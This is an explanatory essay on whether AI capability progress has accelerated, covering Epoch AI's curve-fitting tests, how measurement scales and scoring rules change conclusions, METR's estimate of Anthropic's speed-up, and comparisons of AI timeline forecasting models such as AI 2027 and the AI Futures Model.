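Progress that follows a straight line on one measure can curve upwards on another, so the best-fitting trend may differ between measures. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested this by fitting the same eight curves to each of four measures of capability and checking how well each curve predicted later results.

### Eight curves and four measures

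Two of the measures were the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and METR's 50% time horizon. The researchers built the other two with item response theory: an index of several mathematics benchmarks, and an index of results on WeirdML, the test of machine-learning code for unusual problems. Each curve relates the measure to the date:

| Curve | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| Straight line | The same gain every year |
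| Reasoning split | Two separate lines, one for reasoning systems and one for all others |
| Line with a possible break | One line, or a line that changes slope once if the data justify it |
| Log-augmented line | The yearly gain rises, but more and more slowly |
| Quadratic | The yearly gain rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | The gain rises with a power of time that the data determine |
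| Exponential | The yearly gain rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbola | The measure reaches infinity at a finite date |

To test a curve, the researchers fitted it to the early part of the record, such as the ECI up to June 2024, and used it to predict the later results. They then added one more result, refitted the curve and made new predictions, and repeated this through the record. They chose in advance to judge the curves mainly by their errors over the next six months. They measured these errors as root mean squares, which give large misses extra weight. For example, predictions that miss by 1, 2 and 5 points have a root mean square error of 3.2 points, although the average miss is 2.7.

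Separate trends for reasoning and non-reasoning systems predicted best on the ECI, time horizons and the mathematics index, but a single straight line predicted best on WeirdML. On the first three measures, reasoning systems started at a higher level than the others and then improved two to three times as fast. The main conclusions held across four ways of preparing the data, which the researchers tried partly because a burst of releases can look like faster progress.

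Epoch AI suggests two reasons why WeirdML might differ. First, AI systems get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, and developers have not aimed their recent reinforcement learning at such conditions. Second, the WeirdML record covers only about a year before reasoning systems appeared, so a bend in the trend would be hard to detect.

The study gives stronger evidence that progress sped up than about what will happen next. On each of the other three measures, several curves that bend upwards also predicted well, and curves that agree over six months can differ enormously later. Suppose a measure is rising by 15 points a year, and this rate is rising by 6 points a year. If a quadratic and a hyperbola both match these figures, the quadratic predicts a gain of 8.25 points in the next six months and the hyperbola predicts 8.33. After four years the quadratic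 has gained 108 points and the hyperbola 300, and a year later the hyperbola reaches infinity.

Testing on later data doesn't remove all hindsight, because the researchers chose their eight candidate curves in 2026, when they already knew that reasoning systems had changed the trend. A forecaster in early 2024 would have had little reason to include the reasoning split.

### Taking logarithms first

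Epoch AI took the logarithm of each time horizon before fitting any curve, because the logarithms rise along a roughly straight line. Horizons therefore count as accelerating in the study only if their doubling time gets shorter. If Epoch AI had fitted curves to the horizons in minutes, steady doubling would also have counted as acceleration.

Taking logarithms also changes how much each error counts. On METR's newer tasks, GPT-4's horizon is 3.5 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5's was first measured at 320 minutes. A prediction that is 20% too low is off by 0.7 minutes for GPT-4 and by 64 minutes for Opus 4.5. If the errors are squared, the one for Opus 4.5 counts about 8,400 times as much, so a test in minutes would mostly favor the curve that best fits the latest few systems. In logarithms, the two errors count equally.

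The ECI doesn't need this step because the equation that produces its scores already makes its points correspond to log-odds. With time horizons, the researchers chose the scale when they analysed the data.

Logarithms are a reasonable choice for horizons, since forecasters usually care more about being wrong by a factor of two than by ten minutes. But the finding that three of the four measures accelerated applies to horizons counted in doublings and an index counted in log-odds.

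### Harder tests joined to easier ones

Most people attribute the bend in 2024 to reasoning systems. Critics of the measures suggest instead that it comes from joining easier tests to harder ones that separate AI systems more sharply.

Suppose a long task has ten steps, and an AI system must get all of them right. If its success rate on single steps rises from 90% to 95%, its success rate on the whole task rises from 35% to 60%. Steady progress on single steps would look slow on a test of single steps and fast on a test of long tasks. A measure that combines the two tests should correct for this difference. If it corrects too little, progress will appear to speed up where the measure moves from the first test to the second.

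METR's task set joins two kinds of work. The easiest quarter of the tasks are very short, single-step pieces of software work, and most of the rest are longer projects. Critics point out that AI systems' scores started to rise faster once they had passed about 25%, which is where the short tasks end. The trend is also steeper when METR calculates it from the longer tasks alone.

One result supports the idea that the two kinds of task don't fit on one curve. Changing all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on short tasks to successes in the data lowers its 50% horizon by about 25%, though more successes should not make a system look less capable. This happens because METR fits one curve to all of a system's results, and unexpected failures on short tasks flatten the curve. Without those failures, the curve is steeper and falls to 50% at a shorter task length.

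For the ECI, critics point to the many new benchmarks released from 2024 onwards, mainly in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. Reasoning systems are strongest in these areas, so the index may have started to measure more of what the new systems were good at. The estimated slopes of these benchmarks are on average about 1.5 times as steep as those of earlier ones, or about twice as steep without the penalty that discourages extreme values.

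The critics concede that this evidence is far from conclusive. If newer benchmarks separate AI systems more finely, the index is supposed to give them steeper slopes, and its scores may be right. The older benchmarks may also have gentle slopes because testers ran them mostly on recent systems, which score close to the maximum.

The straight line on WeirdML fits the critics' account, since a single benchmark has no join, but it fits Epoch's two explanations just as well. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need a large set of similar tasks that could measure every leading system from about 2022 to 2026.

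### Several dates for the speed-up

Researchers have found changes of pace on other measures too, but not at the same time:

| Measure | Systems | Change of pace | New pace relative to old |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECI | All developers | April 2024 | 1.85 times |
| Time horizon, in doublings | All developers | October 2024 | 1.4 times |
| Anthropic's version of the ECI | Anthropic | October 2025 | 1.9 times |
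| Prediction loss on code | OpenAI | February 2026 | 7.1 times |

Epoch AI estimated the two dates in 2024 by fitting two connected lines to data up to December 2025. For the ECI, the 90% interval for the date runs from March 2023 to August 2024, and the interval for the speed-up runs from 1.3 to 3.1 times. The data covered only 17 frontier systems. Two lines fitted better than one in 90% of random resamples by one standard criterion that penalises extra complexity, and in about 80% by another.

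The interval for the date ends before the first reasoning system, OpenAI's o1-preview, came out in September 2024. Requiring the lines to meet may explain this. Suppose progress was 8 points a year until September 2024, when the frontier jumped by 3 points and then began to rise by 15 points a year. The steeper line, extended backwards, meets the earlier one in April, about five months before the jump. A sudden jump in September can therefore look like a gradual change that started in April.

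How much the growth of time horizons has sped up is also uncertain. According to *METR Time Horizons*, horizons now grow about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. That is 3.3 doublings a year instead of 1.6, so the pace has roughly doubled, whereas Epoch found a 40% increase. Part of the difference probably arises because Epoch used horizons from METR's older task set, while the tenfold figure uses the January 2026 set, which makes progress look faster.

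OpenAI's systems show most clearly how the date of an acceleration can depend on the measure. Their progress on the ECI sped up in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning systems, but their progress on prediction loss sped up in 2026, when its base models began to improve much faster. The two dates are consistent because training a system to reason can raise its ECI score without changing the loss of its base model. But a forecaster who followed only loss would have thought 2024 was uneventful, and one who followed only the ECI could not have told whether later gains came from better base models.

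For the same reason, loss can't settle the argument about joined tests. The critics would expect no bend in loss in 2024, because OpenAI tested every base model on the same text. Someone who credits the bend to reasoning systems would also expect no bend in loss.

### Anthropic's faster year

For METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, its staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews with employees and examined internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They estimated that scores on the AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had from March 2024 until then. The 95% interval is 1.5 to 2.8, and alternative analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

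METR also warned that it could be overstating the change. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the speed-up might be limited to well-specified tasks that a computer or an AI system can grade. Including systems from all developers lowers METR's estimate to 1.4 times. According to Bot Mutiny, METR thinks this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its recent gains, or because its systems are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

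In a November 2026 post to *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread that has run since May 2024, nostalgebraist (2024) argued that it would be a mistake to multiply the speed-ups of 2024 and 2025, because OpenAI and Anthropic each sped up only once. Multiplying them would make progress about 3.5 times as fast as it was in 2023. Suppose that company A gains 8 points a year until 2024 and 16 afterwards, while company B gains 9 a year until late 2025 and 18 afterwards. If A leads at first and B later overtakes it, the pace of the frontier goes from 8 to 16 to 18 points a year, whereas multiplying the two doublings would give 32.

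Epoch AI's published scores support part of this argument. OpenAI's best systems gained about 2 points a year between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and about 15 a year from then until GPT-5.2 in December 2025. Anthropic's gained about 11 points a year between Claude 2 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and about 14 a year from then until Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. Only OpenAI's rate changed much in 2024, though these figures are rough because the older systems' scores are very uncertain.

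The rest of the argument is weaker. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) puts the recent trend on METR's chart at about 29 points a year, nearly twice OpenAI's pace after 2024. The frontier therefore seems to have sped up a second time, though METR's figure for all developers suggests it sped up by less than Anthropic did. Multiplying 1.85 by 1.4 gives a pace about 2.6 times that of 2023.

The commenter also asks whether Anthropic's speed-up comes only from large-scale reasoning training, which benefited OpenAI earlier. METR guesses instead that AI's own contribution to research accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but calls this judgment very uncertain. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. The commenter's explanation is still possible, because a company can adopt a better training method without increasing its compute faster. METR also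 acknowledges that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations.

The answer matters for forecasts because a late boost from reasoning training could be a one-time gain, while AI that speeds up AI research could keep increasing the pace of progress.

### A jump or a change of pace

In 2026 Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos, a family of larger systems that scored well above its earlier ones. The company's unreleased systems continue the faster trend, which is evidence that the gain was more than a single jump. Including the newest of them raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times. Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at public systems could argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and then continued at the old pace.

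Capability could also have both jumped and changed pace. When dprkay allowed for both in the same data, the new pace was 1.63 times the old one. The ratio was 1.69 under the assumption that Mythos began to speed up research only after ten weeks.

Suppose that a forecaster's threshold is 30 points away and the old pace was 15 points a year. The wait is 13 months if the pace rose to 1.9 times the old one, 15 months if it rose to 1.63 times, and two years if there was only a jump and the pace stayed the same. Whether the pace changed therefore matters more here than exactly how much it changed.

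Even an agreed speed-up has a different size in different quantities. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, starts from the assumption that AI has made capabilities progress at Anthropic twice as fast and works back to how much it must be helping the researchers:

- If training compute grows no faster than before, algorithmic efficiency has to supply all of the extra growth in effective compute. Should training compute and efficiency have contributed equally in the past, efficiency must now grow three times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.
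- Better algorithms come from researchers' work and from experiments, which need compute. If both matter equally and the compute for experiments is fixed, the amount of work has to rise by the square of the speed-up, so by four to nine times.
- Easy improvements run out sooner when research is faster, so keeping up the new pace takes still more work. Cotra's rough estimate for the present is ten times.

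Cotra stresses that the last figure could be much too high or too low. "AI has doubled the pace of progress" and "AI has made researchers ten times as productive" could therefore describe the same evidence. If a forecasting model sets its threshold at a twentyfold uplift for programmers, the tenfold figure puts AI much closer to that threshold than the twofold figure does.

### Abilities that seemed to appear suddenly

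Researchers have argued before about whether an apparent change in capability came from the AI systems or from the measure. In 2022, several groups reported "emergent" abilities, which small language models lacked and larger ones seemed to gain abruptly. This worried people who wanted to predict what larger systems could do.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo showed in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps came from the scoring rule. Suppose an addition problem has a five-digit answer, and three models of increasing size get each digit right 50%, 70% and 90% of the time. If a rule gives credit only when the whole answer is right, they score 3%, 17% and 59%. Their accuracy per digit rises by 20 points each time, but their score rises by 14 points and then by 42.

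When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's arithmetic with a rule that gave partial credit, the sharp jumps in its scores became smooth improvements. They also found that more than 90% of the reported emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, appeared under two scoring rules, both of which give an answer full credit or none.

Later work found that this explanation doesn't cover every case. Du and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained models of several sizes and tracked their results as their prediction loss fell. On some tasks, the models did no better than chance until the loss fell below a certain level, and then began to improve. The pattern remained with a continuous score. Another reason multiple-choice results are hard to predict, Schaeffer and other colleagues found in 2024, is that they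 depend on how much probability a model gives to each wrong option as well as to the right one.

Which score is better depends on its use. Someone who needs a correct sum gets no benefit from four correct digits out of five, so for that person the sudden jump is real. The smoother score is more useful to a forecaster because it can show progress before the jump.

### Errors in hours and errors in doublings

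The scale also affects which forecast counts as more accurate. Suppose one forecaster predicts that an AI system will have a time horizon of 1.5 hours, another predicts 8 hours, and the true value turns out to be 4 hours.

| Forecast | Error in hours | Squared | Error in doublings | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 hours | 2.5 | 6.25 | 1.42 | 2 |
| 8 hours | 4 | 16 | 1 | 1 |

The forecast of 1.5 hours is closer than the forecast of 8 hours when the error is measured in hours, but further off when it is measured in doublings. This reversal happens whether or not the errors are squared. In hours, any forecast below the actual value of 4 hours misses by less than 4 hours, so even a forecast of one minute would beat the forecast of 8 hours. In doublings, a low forecast has to be above 2 hours to beat it.

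Switching from hours to minutes multiplies every error by 60, and moving the zero of the ECI leaves the errors unchanged, so neither affects how the forecasts rank. Only a change that stretches some parts of the scale more than others can reverse the ranking. Squared errors can therefore rank forecasts reliably on an interval scale, but not on a scale that only puts systems in order.

The scale used to score forecasts affects what an honest forecaster should predict. Suppose a forecaster thinks horizons of 1, 4 and 16 hours are equally likely and has to give a single number. Predicting the average, 7 hours, minimises the expected squared error in hours. If the error is measured in doublings instead, the three horizons are 0, 2 and 4 doublings from one hour, so the best prediction is the average of 2 doublings, or 4 hours. The forecaster therefore needs to know which scale the judge will use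 before choosing a number.

### Scoring probabilities instead

Forecasters can avoid this problem by giving a probability for every possible result. A judge can then use the log score, which is the logarithm of the probability density that a forecast gave to the actual result. The density is the probability per unit, such as per hour. A higher score is better.

Suppose both forecasters now give bell curves on the doubling scale, each centred on its forecaster's old prediction, with a standard deviation of one doubling. The result is again 4 hours.

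| Scale | Score of the 1.5-hour forecast | Score of the 8-hour forecast | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doublings | −1.92 | −1.42 | 0.50 |
| Hours | −2.94 | −2.44 | 0.50 |
| Minutes | −7.03 | −6.53 | 0.50 |

The scores change with the scale, but the difference between them doesn't. If x is the horizon in hours and y = log₂(x) is the horizon in doublings, the densities on the two scales are related by:

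density in y = density in x × (x × ln 2)

The factor in brackets corrects for the fact that a doubling covers more hours when the horizon is long. Taking logarithms turns it into an added term:

score in y = score in x + ln(x × ln 2)

At 4 hours, the added term is 1.02. It depends on the result and the scale but not on the forecast, so it cancels when a judge subtracts one forecaster's score from the other's. The difference of 0.50 means that, on any scale, the 8-hour forecast gave the actual result about 1.65 times as much probability density as the other forecast did.

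Forecasts of yes-or-no events have the same advantage, because a horizon passes 24 hours on the same day whether people measure it in hours or in doublings. The scale therefore makes no difference to whether a forecaster was right to give that event a 70% chance. But the continuous ranked probability score, another common way to score probability forecasts, depends on the scale just as ordinary errors do, because it measures how far a forecast's probability lies from the result.

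The log score solves the problem only for forecasters who have stated probabilities. Most trend lines give a single number for each date, so someone has to add the uncertainty. In the example, both forecasters used a standard deviation of one doubling. If they use 3 hours instead, the 1.5-hour forecast wins by 0.54 on every scale. The result still depends on the choice between hours and doublings, but through the forecasts' uncertainty instead of the scoring rule.

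There may be good reasons to prefer one scale over another. A bell curve centred on a time horizon of 1.5 hours, with a standard deviation of 3 hours, gives a 31% chance of a horizon below zero. A horizon cannot be negative, so measuring it in doublings is clearly more suitable than measuring it in hours. The same check cannot be applied to an index whose zero is arbitrary, because values below zero are possible there.

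The log score also does not show whether capability is accelerating. It can show that one forecast of time horizons was better than another, but not whether hours, doublings or some other unit comes closest to measuring equal steps in ability.

The cancellation also requires each result on one scale to correspond to exactly one result on the other. A benchmark with a ceiling doesn't meet this condition, because systems with horizons of 40 and 400 hours might both score 100%. Time horizons and the ECI don't meet it either. Systems that do well on one usually do well on the other, but two systems with the same ECI score can have different horizons, so no fixed factor converts a forecast of one into a forecast of the other.

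## When two forecasting models can be tested against each other

To find out which of two forecasting models is better, a judge needs predictions from both about the same quantity. The predictions should cover the same dates and be based on the same information, and the judge should choose the scoring rule before seeing the results. Few pairs of AI forecasts meet all four conditions.

A comparison of two forecasting models should account for how far ahead each one predicted, because distant predictions are harder. A forecaster who was 40% off after five years may have done better than one who was 20% off after six months. The comparison should also account for what each forecaster already knew. Anyone who builds a model in 2025 has seen the years up to 2024, so reproducing them is weak evidence that the model can predict. Some forecasters also have information that others don't. In *AI Futures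 Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which describes the AI Futures Project's main forecasting model, Kokotajlo mentions private information that pointed towards earlier dates.

The scoring rule can change the result even for a single forecast. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published AI 2027, a detailed scenario of AI progress through 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, compared the scenario's predictions for 2025 with what happened. When they averaged by category of prediction, progress was at 58% to 66% of the scenario's pace. When they averaged over individual predictions, the mean was 75% and the median 84%. They consider the higher figures a worse guide, but readers would not have to decide which figures to use if the scenario had included a grading rule.

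### Three forecasting models compared

Biological anchors, the Direct Approach and the AI Futures Model all produce dates for very capable AI, but they differ in most other respects.

| | Biological anchors (2020) | Direct Approach (2023) | AI Futures Model (December 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | Spending, hardware prices, algorithms | Spending, hardware prices, algorithms | Compute, human researchers, and AI's own research |
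| Capability measure | Training compute, adjusted for better algorithms | Prediction loss | Time horizon at 80% success |
| Threshold | Compute inferred from brains, genomes or evolution | Loss at which AI-written papers pass for real ones | Horizon at which AI could replace a company's programmers |
| Event | Transformative AI | Transformative AI | Automated Coder, then later milestones |
| Median date | About 2050 | 2029 | 2029 (Kokotajlo), late 2030 (Lifland) |

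The Direct Approach's median year for AI transforming the economy is 2029, which is also the median year for AI replacing programmers in Kokotajlo's version of the AI Futures Model. If AI replaces programmers that year but doesn't transform the economy until 2036, Kokotajlo's median will have been right and the Direct Approach's will have been seven years too early.

All three forecasts translate their threshold into an amount of compute and then predict when a developer will reach it, so we can compare their assumptions about prices, spending and algorithmic efficiency with what happened. Cotra's assumptions about prices and spending were fairly accurate, but the one about efficiency was poor. The AI Futures Model also predicts time horizons and how much AI speeds up research, and METR has published estimates of both. The Direct Approach is harder to check because its scaling law describes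 loss on internet text, while OpenAI's published losses were measured on its own code.

These checks do little to test whether the thresholds are right. Suppose two forecasters both expect effective compute to grow tenfold a year from 10²⁸ FLOP today. One puts the threshold for transformative AI at 10³⁰ FLOP and the other at 10³⁴, so their dates are two and six years away. For the next two years they make identical predictions about compute, so even if those predictions all came true, they would not favour either forecaster.

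Once effective compute passes 10³⁰ FLOP without any transformation, the lower threshold looks wrong, though the higher one is still untested. Cotra's lifetime anchor may already have failed in this way, since GPT-6 Astra's effective compute exceeds it if algorithmic efficiency has risen at least threefold a year. But that anchor had only 5% of the weight, so dropping it hardly changes the forecast.

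### Inside the AI Futures Model

The simplest way to forecast when the Automated Coder will arrive is to extend METR's time horizon trend until it reaches the horizon such a system would need. The AI Futures Model builds on this idea but relates horizons to effective compute instead of calendar time, because spending on chips and researchers may not keep growing at its present rate. It also accounts for AI speeding up the research that improves algorithms.

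The forecasters then have to decide how much effective compute each doubling of the horizon takes. They measure this in orders of magnitude. If the next doubling takes τ orders of magnitude and each later one takes d times as much as the one before, then n doublings take:

τ × (1 − dⁿ) / (1 − d)

When d is 1, every doubling takes the same amount and the total is simply τ × n. The forecasters' median estimate for d was 0.92, so each doubling is 8% easier than the last. Here are the requirements for a system that starts with a one-hour horizon, with an invented value of 0.3 for τ:

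| Horizon needed | Doublings | Orders of magnitude if d = 1 | Orders of magnitude if d = 0.92 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working year (2,000 hours) | 11 | 3.29 | 2.25 |
| 100 working years | 17.6 | 5.28 | 2.89 |
| No limit | Infinitely many | Never reached | 3.75 |

If effective compute grows tenfold a year, each figure is also the wait in years. Raising the threshold from one working year to 100 delays the event by two years if d is 1, but by less than eight months if d is 0.92. Assuming that doublings get easier therefore brings the forecast date forward and makes the exact threshold less important.

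In the full model, changing the same assumption moved Kokotajlo's date for the Automated Coder by five years, from 2029 with doublings that get easier to 2034 with equal doublings and all other settings unchanged. If the horizon doubled about every four months, as it had recently, the date with equal doublings was 2030. Kokotajlo wasn't sure that the other settings should stay the same. Someone who expects equal doublings may understand time horizons differently, and so may want a different threshold.

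After the Automated Coder, the model tracks "research taste", the skill of choosing good experiments and learning from them. Better taste leads to faster progress, which improves taste further, but experiments still need compute and good ideas become harder to find. In Lifland's version, full coding automation led to superintelligence within a year in 26% of simulations.

The forecasters changed their dates by years, and little of the change came from new data. With Lifland's median settings and the assumption that doublings get easier, the model behind AI 2027 predicted a "superhuman coder", a milestone similar to the Automated Coder, in January 2027. The new model predicted one in December 2031. The forecasters estimate that about two of the five years came from expecting AI to speed up research less before that point. They attribute one year each to slower growth in compute and staff,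 counting the compute that experiments need, and revised settings, mostly for time horizons.

### Anchoring on research speed-up

In December 2025 Kokotajlo already thought that coding uplift would be a much better trend to extrapolate than time horizons, but there was too little data. Using uplift also requires a different method, because the AI Futures Model calculates it from how human programmers and AI agents share the work, whereas time horizons come from outside the model.

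The AI Futures Project explained the change in its August 2026 update. Three things determine uplift in the model: its present value, the spread of difficulty among coding tasks, and the level of capability at which AI can do all of them. When the forecasters use time horizons, they extend an outside trend to find that level of capability. When they use uplift, they enter its current growth rate and the model calculates the level of capability that fits, so they no longer have to guess what horizon an Automated Coder would need.

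The August update also tried revenue as an anchor. Revenue at the leading AI company had grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), so the forecasters guessed the company's revenue at the time of the Automated Coder and worked out the corresponding level of capability. All three anchors gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as a reason to be somewhat more confident.

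That agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between three separate models would be. The anchors mainly change one part of a shared model, and the same few people estimated the inputs for all of them. The update says that the forecasters may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views, and that Lifland saw the results of a simplified uplift calculation before choosing inputs for the full one.

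The model did badly in its clearest test, which came three months later and checked a probability given in advance for a particular quantity and date. In August, even Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by at least 1.7 times in November. Lifland and colleagues then used METR's assessment of Anthropic to estimate a speed-up of 1.7 times.

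However, the result is uncertain, so a forecast may fail the test because of an error in the measurement rather than in the forecast. METR would not be surprised if Anthropic's total speed-up were only 1.3 times, in which case AI's contribution would be even smaller.

Lifland and colleagues responded partly by keeping only the simulations that matched the 1.7-fold speed-up. In these, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. That milestone is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. The dates became later when the team also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026. Discarding simulations that don't fit is a standard way to learn from new evidence. But the remaining simulations were ones the model's builders had considered very unlikely, so the builders had less reason to check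 that the settings made sense together.

### Two curves through the same record

A dispute over the earlier AI 2027 model shows why a good fit to past data can't settle which forecast is right. In June 2025 a writer known as titotal published a long critique of the model, arguing in part that many different curves fit the past time horizons well but give very different forecasts. The AI 2027 team agreed, but defended the curve it had given substantial weight, in which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less effective compute than the last.

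Suppose that time horizons have grown from 15 minutes to 4 hours in 26 months. One curve fitted to this record doubles every 6.6 months. Another fitted curve has each doubling take 10% less time than the one before, and its next doubling will take five months.

| Time | Steady doubling | Doublings that get quicker |
|---|---|---|
| 26 months ago | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 12 months ago | 67 minutes | 58 minutes |
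| Now | 4 hours | 4 hours |
| In 12 months | 14 hours | 24 hours |
| In 24 months | 51 hours | 295 hours |
| In 36 months | 180 hours | 17,000 hours |
| In 50 months | 790 hours | No limit |

Past measurements can't distinguish these curves, because a year ago they were nine minutes apart, far less than the uncertainty in METR's measurements. Another year of data might not distinguish them either, because that uncertainty grows once AI systems solve nearly all of the tasks. By the time the difference is obvious, METR may not have long enough tasks to measure it. Kokotajlo worried in December 2025 that METR would give up measuring horizons by 2027, and that nobody could then tell steady growth from growth towards infinity.

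Titotal also pointed out that the times for all future doublings on the accelerating curve add up to 5 / (1 − 0.9) = 50 months, whatever the horizon is today. A system that could only manage tasks of 15 nanoseconds would still reach an infinite horizon on the same date. The authors replied that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the present doubling time, because the ease of each doubling depends on how capable the systems already are.

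Their main argument for the accelerating curve was theoretical, not drawn from the data. An AI system that is better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon by METR's measure. If developers can build such a system with finite compute, horizons must at some point grow faster than exponentially. The authors also expect long tasks to rely on shared skills such as planning and noticing mistakes, so a system that improves at some long tasks should improve at others.

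The argument makes some acceleration likely but doesn't establish when it would start. Horizons could double at a steady rate until they reach several years, and only then rise much faster. For a forecaster whose threshold is a one-month horizon, that would be the same as steady doubling.

The critique also found a programming mistake. The model assumed that AI was speeding up research by a factor of 1.1 and would speed it up by a factor of 8.5 at the superhuman-coder stage, and it interpolated between them. At the halfway point, it used the geometric mean of the two factors, 3.06. Lifland had meant to apply the geometric mean only to the part of each factor above 1, which gives 1.87. As with Kokotajlo's uplift figures, the result depended on whether no help from AI counted as one or as zero.

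Fixing this mistake alone moved the median date nine months later. Together with corrections from another critic and from the authors themselves, it moved the median from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%, even though the past horizons had not changed. Checking the model's code and assumptions taught the authors more than another comparison of curves would have.

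### Translating one measure into another

When two forecasting models use different measures, a judge can try to convert one into the other. Ho and colleagues related scores on the original version of the ECI to METR's 50% time horizons. They fitted a line to about 60% of the AI systems that had both and checked it on the rest:

time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69 × C − 4.58)

The R² between the capability score, C, and the logarithm of the horizon was 0.85, which is a correlation of about 0.92. Single benchmarks were usually less predictive, with a median R² of 0.62 among the 18 that had enough data.

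The formula converts GPT-5's score of 2.65 to 181 minutes. METR measured 138 minutes on its old tasks and 214 on its new ones, so the conversion is about as accurate as the measurements. Its accuracy for newer systems is less clear. Rescaling their ECI scores gives 21 hours for Claude Fable 5 and 124 hours for Claude Fable 5.2. In November, Kinniment and colleagues reported a highest horizon of 27 hours for public systems, which is close to the first figure and far below the second. Epoch's change of method or METR's new tasks may explain some of the difference.

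Because the formula is exponential, small errors in the score become large errors in the horizon. Ho and colleagues translated their forecast for October 2028, a score of about 4.4, into a horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. Entering exactly 4.4 into the formula gives about 1,900 hours, or 11 weeks, while 4.5 gives 17 weeks. These weeks are 168 hours long. In 40-hour working weeks, 1,900 hours is most of a year. Comparing this forecast with one expressed in working weeks, without converting the units, would therefore introduce an error of two doublings.

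To see how conversion errors affect a date, suppose that a forecaster's threshold is a horizon of one working year, or 2,000 hours. The formula puts this at 192 ECI points. At the recent rate of 14 points a year, starting from the trend's value of 170 on January 1, 2027, the frontier gets there in mid-2028. The next table shows what happens when one part of the calculation changes:

| What is uncertain | Range | ECI points needed | Spread of dates |
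|---|---|---|---|
| How far a system lies from the fitted line | A factor of 3 either way | 185–199 | 1.0 years |
| The slope of the line | 3.2–4.2 | 185–201 | 1.1 years |
| The horizon that marks the event | 1 month–100 years of work | 176–222 | 3.3 years |

The first row assumes that horizons in the data have a standard deviation of 2.5 doublings. With an R² of 0.85, the errors then have a standard deviation of about one doubling, and 90% of systems lie within a factor of 3 of the line. The second row tilts the line around a score of 2, near the middle of the data. A tilt that hardly changes the predictions for systems near that score has a large effect at 2,000 hours, which is far beyond any horizon METR has measured.

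The threshold has the widest range, and better conversion doesn't narrow it. In the December 2025 post, Kokotajlo himself is unsure whether an 80% horizon of one month would be enough for an Automated Coder or whether it would take 100 years. Cotra gives a reason to consider even lower values. A year-long software project usually consists of smaller pieces that different people can do, so AI systems that could reliably finish 80-hour tasks might be able to handle a project of any size by dividing it up. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, partly because dividing a project well is itself a long task.

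Converting a benchmark horizon into real work introduces another error. Naam estimates that, at 80% success, the horizons in the original AI 2027 scenario are 111 times as long as those for actual work at OpenAI and 114 times as long as those at Google. A factor of 111 is almost seven doublings, or about two years of progress if horizons double every 3.6 months.

### Converting compute into time horizons

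A conversion from compute to time horizons would connect biological anchors with the AI Futures Model. *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)* attempted a rough conversion by plotting METR's horizons against Epoch AI's estimates of training compute. Ten times the compute was associated with a horizon 5 times as long across all the systems, and 3.2 times as long among four GPT systems.

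If compute grows 4.3-fold a year, going from a 4-hour horizon to a 2,000-hour one would take 6.1 years under the first relation and 8.4 years under the second. Neither relation isolates the effect of compute, because systems with more compute are usually newer and also have better algorithms. For example, Qwen2 72B used about as much compute as GPT-3.5 but has a much longer horizon.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) avoided this problem by comparing systems of different sizes within the same family, whose developers had used the same algorithms for every size. It covered the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families and estimated most of the time horizons from benchmark scores. On logarithmic scales, horizons rose with compute along roughly straight lines with similar slopes. Fitting a single slope to all 30 data points gave an R² of 0.906, or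 0.949 after adjusting for how efficiently each system had used its training compute.

These numbers look better than Ho and colleagues' 0.85, but they measure something different. Whitfill and colleagues gave every combination of family and benchmark its own starting level, so the R² measures only how well the shared slope explains the remaining differences. The slope can be used to estimate how much longer the horizon would be if a developer trained a larger member of a known family, but not to predict a new family's horizon from compute alone, because the new family's starting level depends on its algorithms.

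Whitfill and colleagues combined this result with an assumption that the growth of algorithmic efficiency depends on the growth of compute for experiments. Horizons then grow in proportion to a company's total research compute:

growth of horizon = c × growth of research compute

If research compute goes from doubling every six months to doubling every year, horizons also take twice as long to double. A forecast based on OpenAI's own projections of its spending puts a one-month horizon at 50% success in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. At 80% success, the delay is seven years, because that milestone comes later and more of the progress towards it happens after compute growth has slowed.

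Whitfill and colleagues' forecast and the AI Futures Model both predict METR's time horizons, so a judge can compare them without conversion. They differ on what happens as AI does more of the research. In the AI Futures Model, this speeds up progress. Whitfill and colleagues assume that compute is the bottleneck, which rules out an intelligence explosion driven by software alone.

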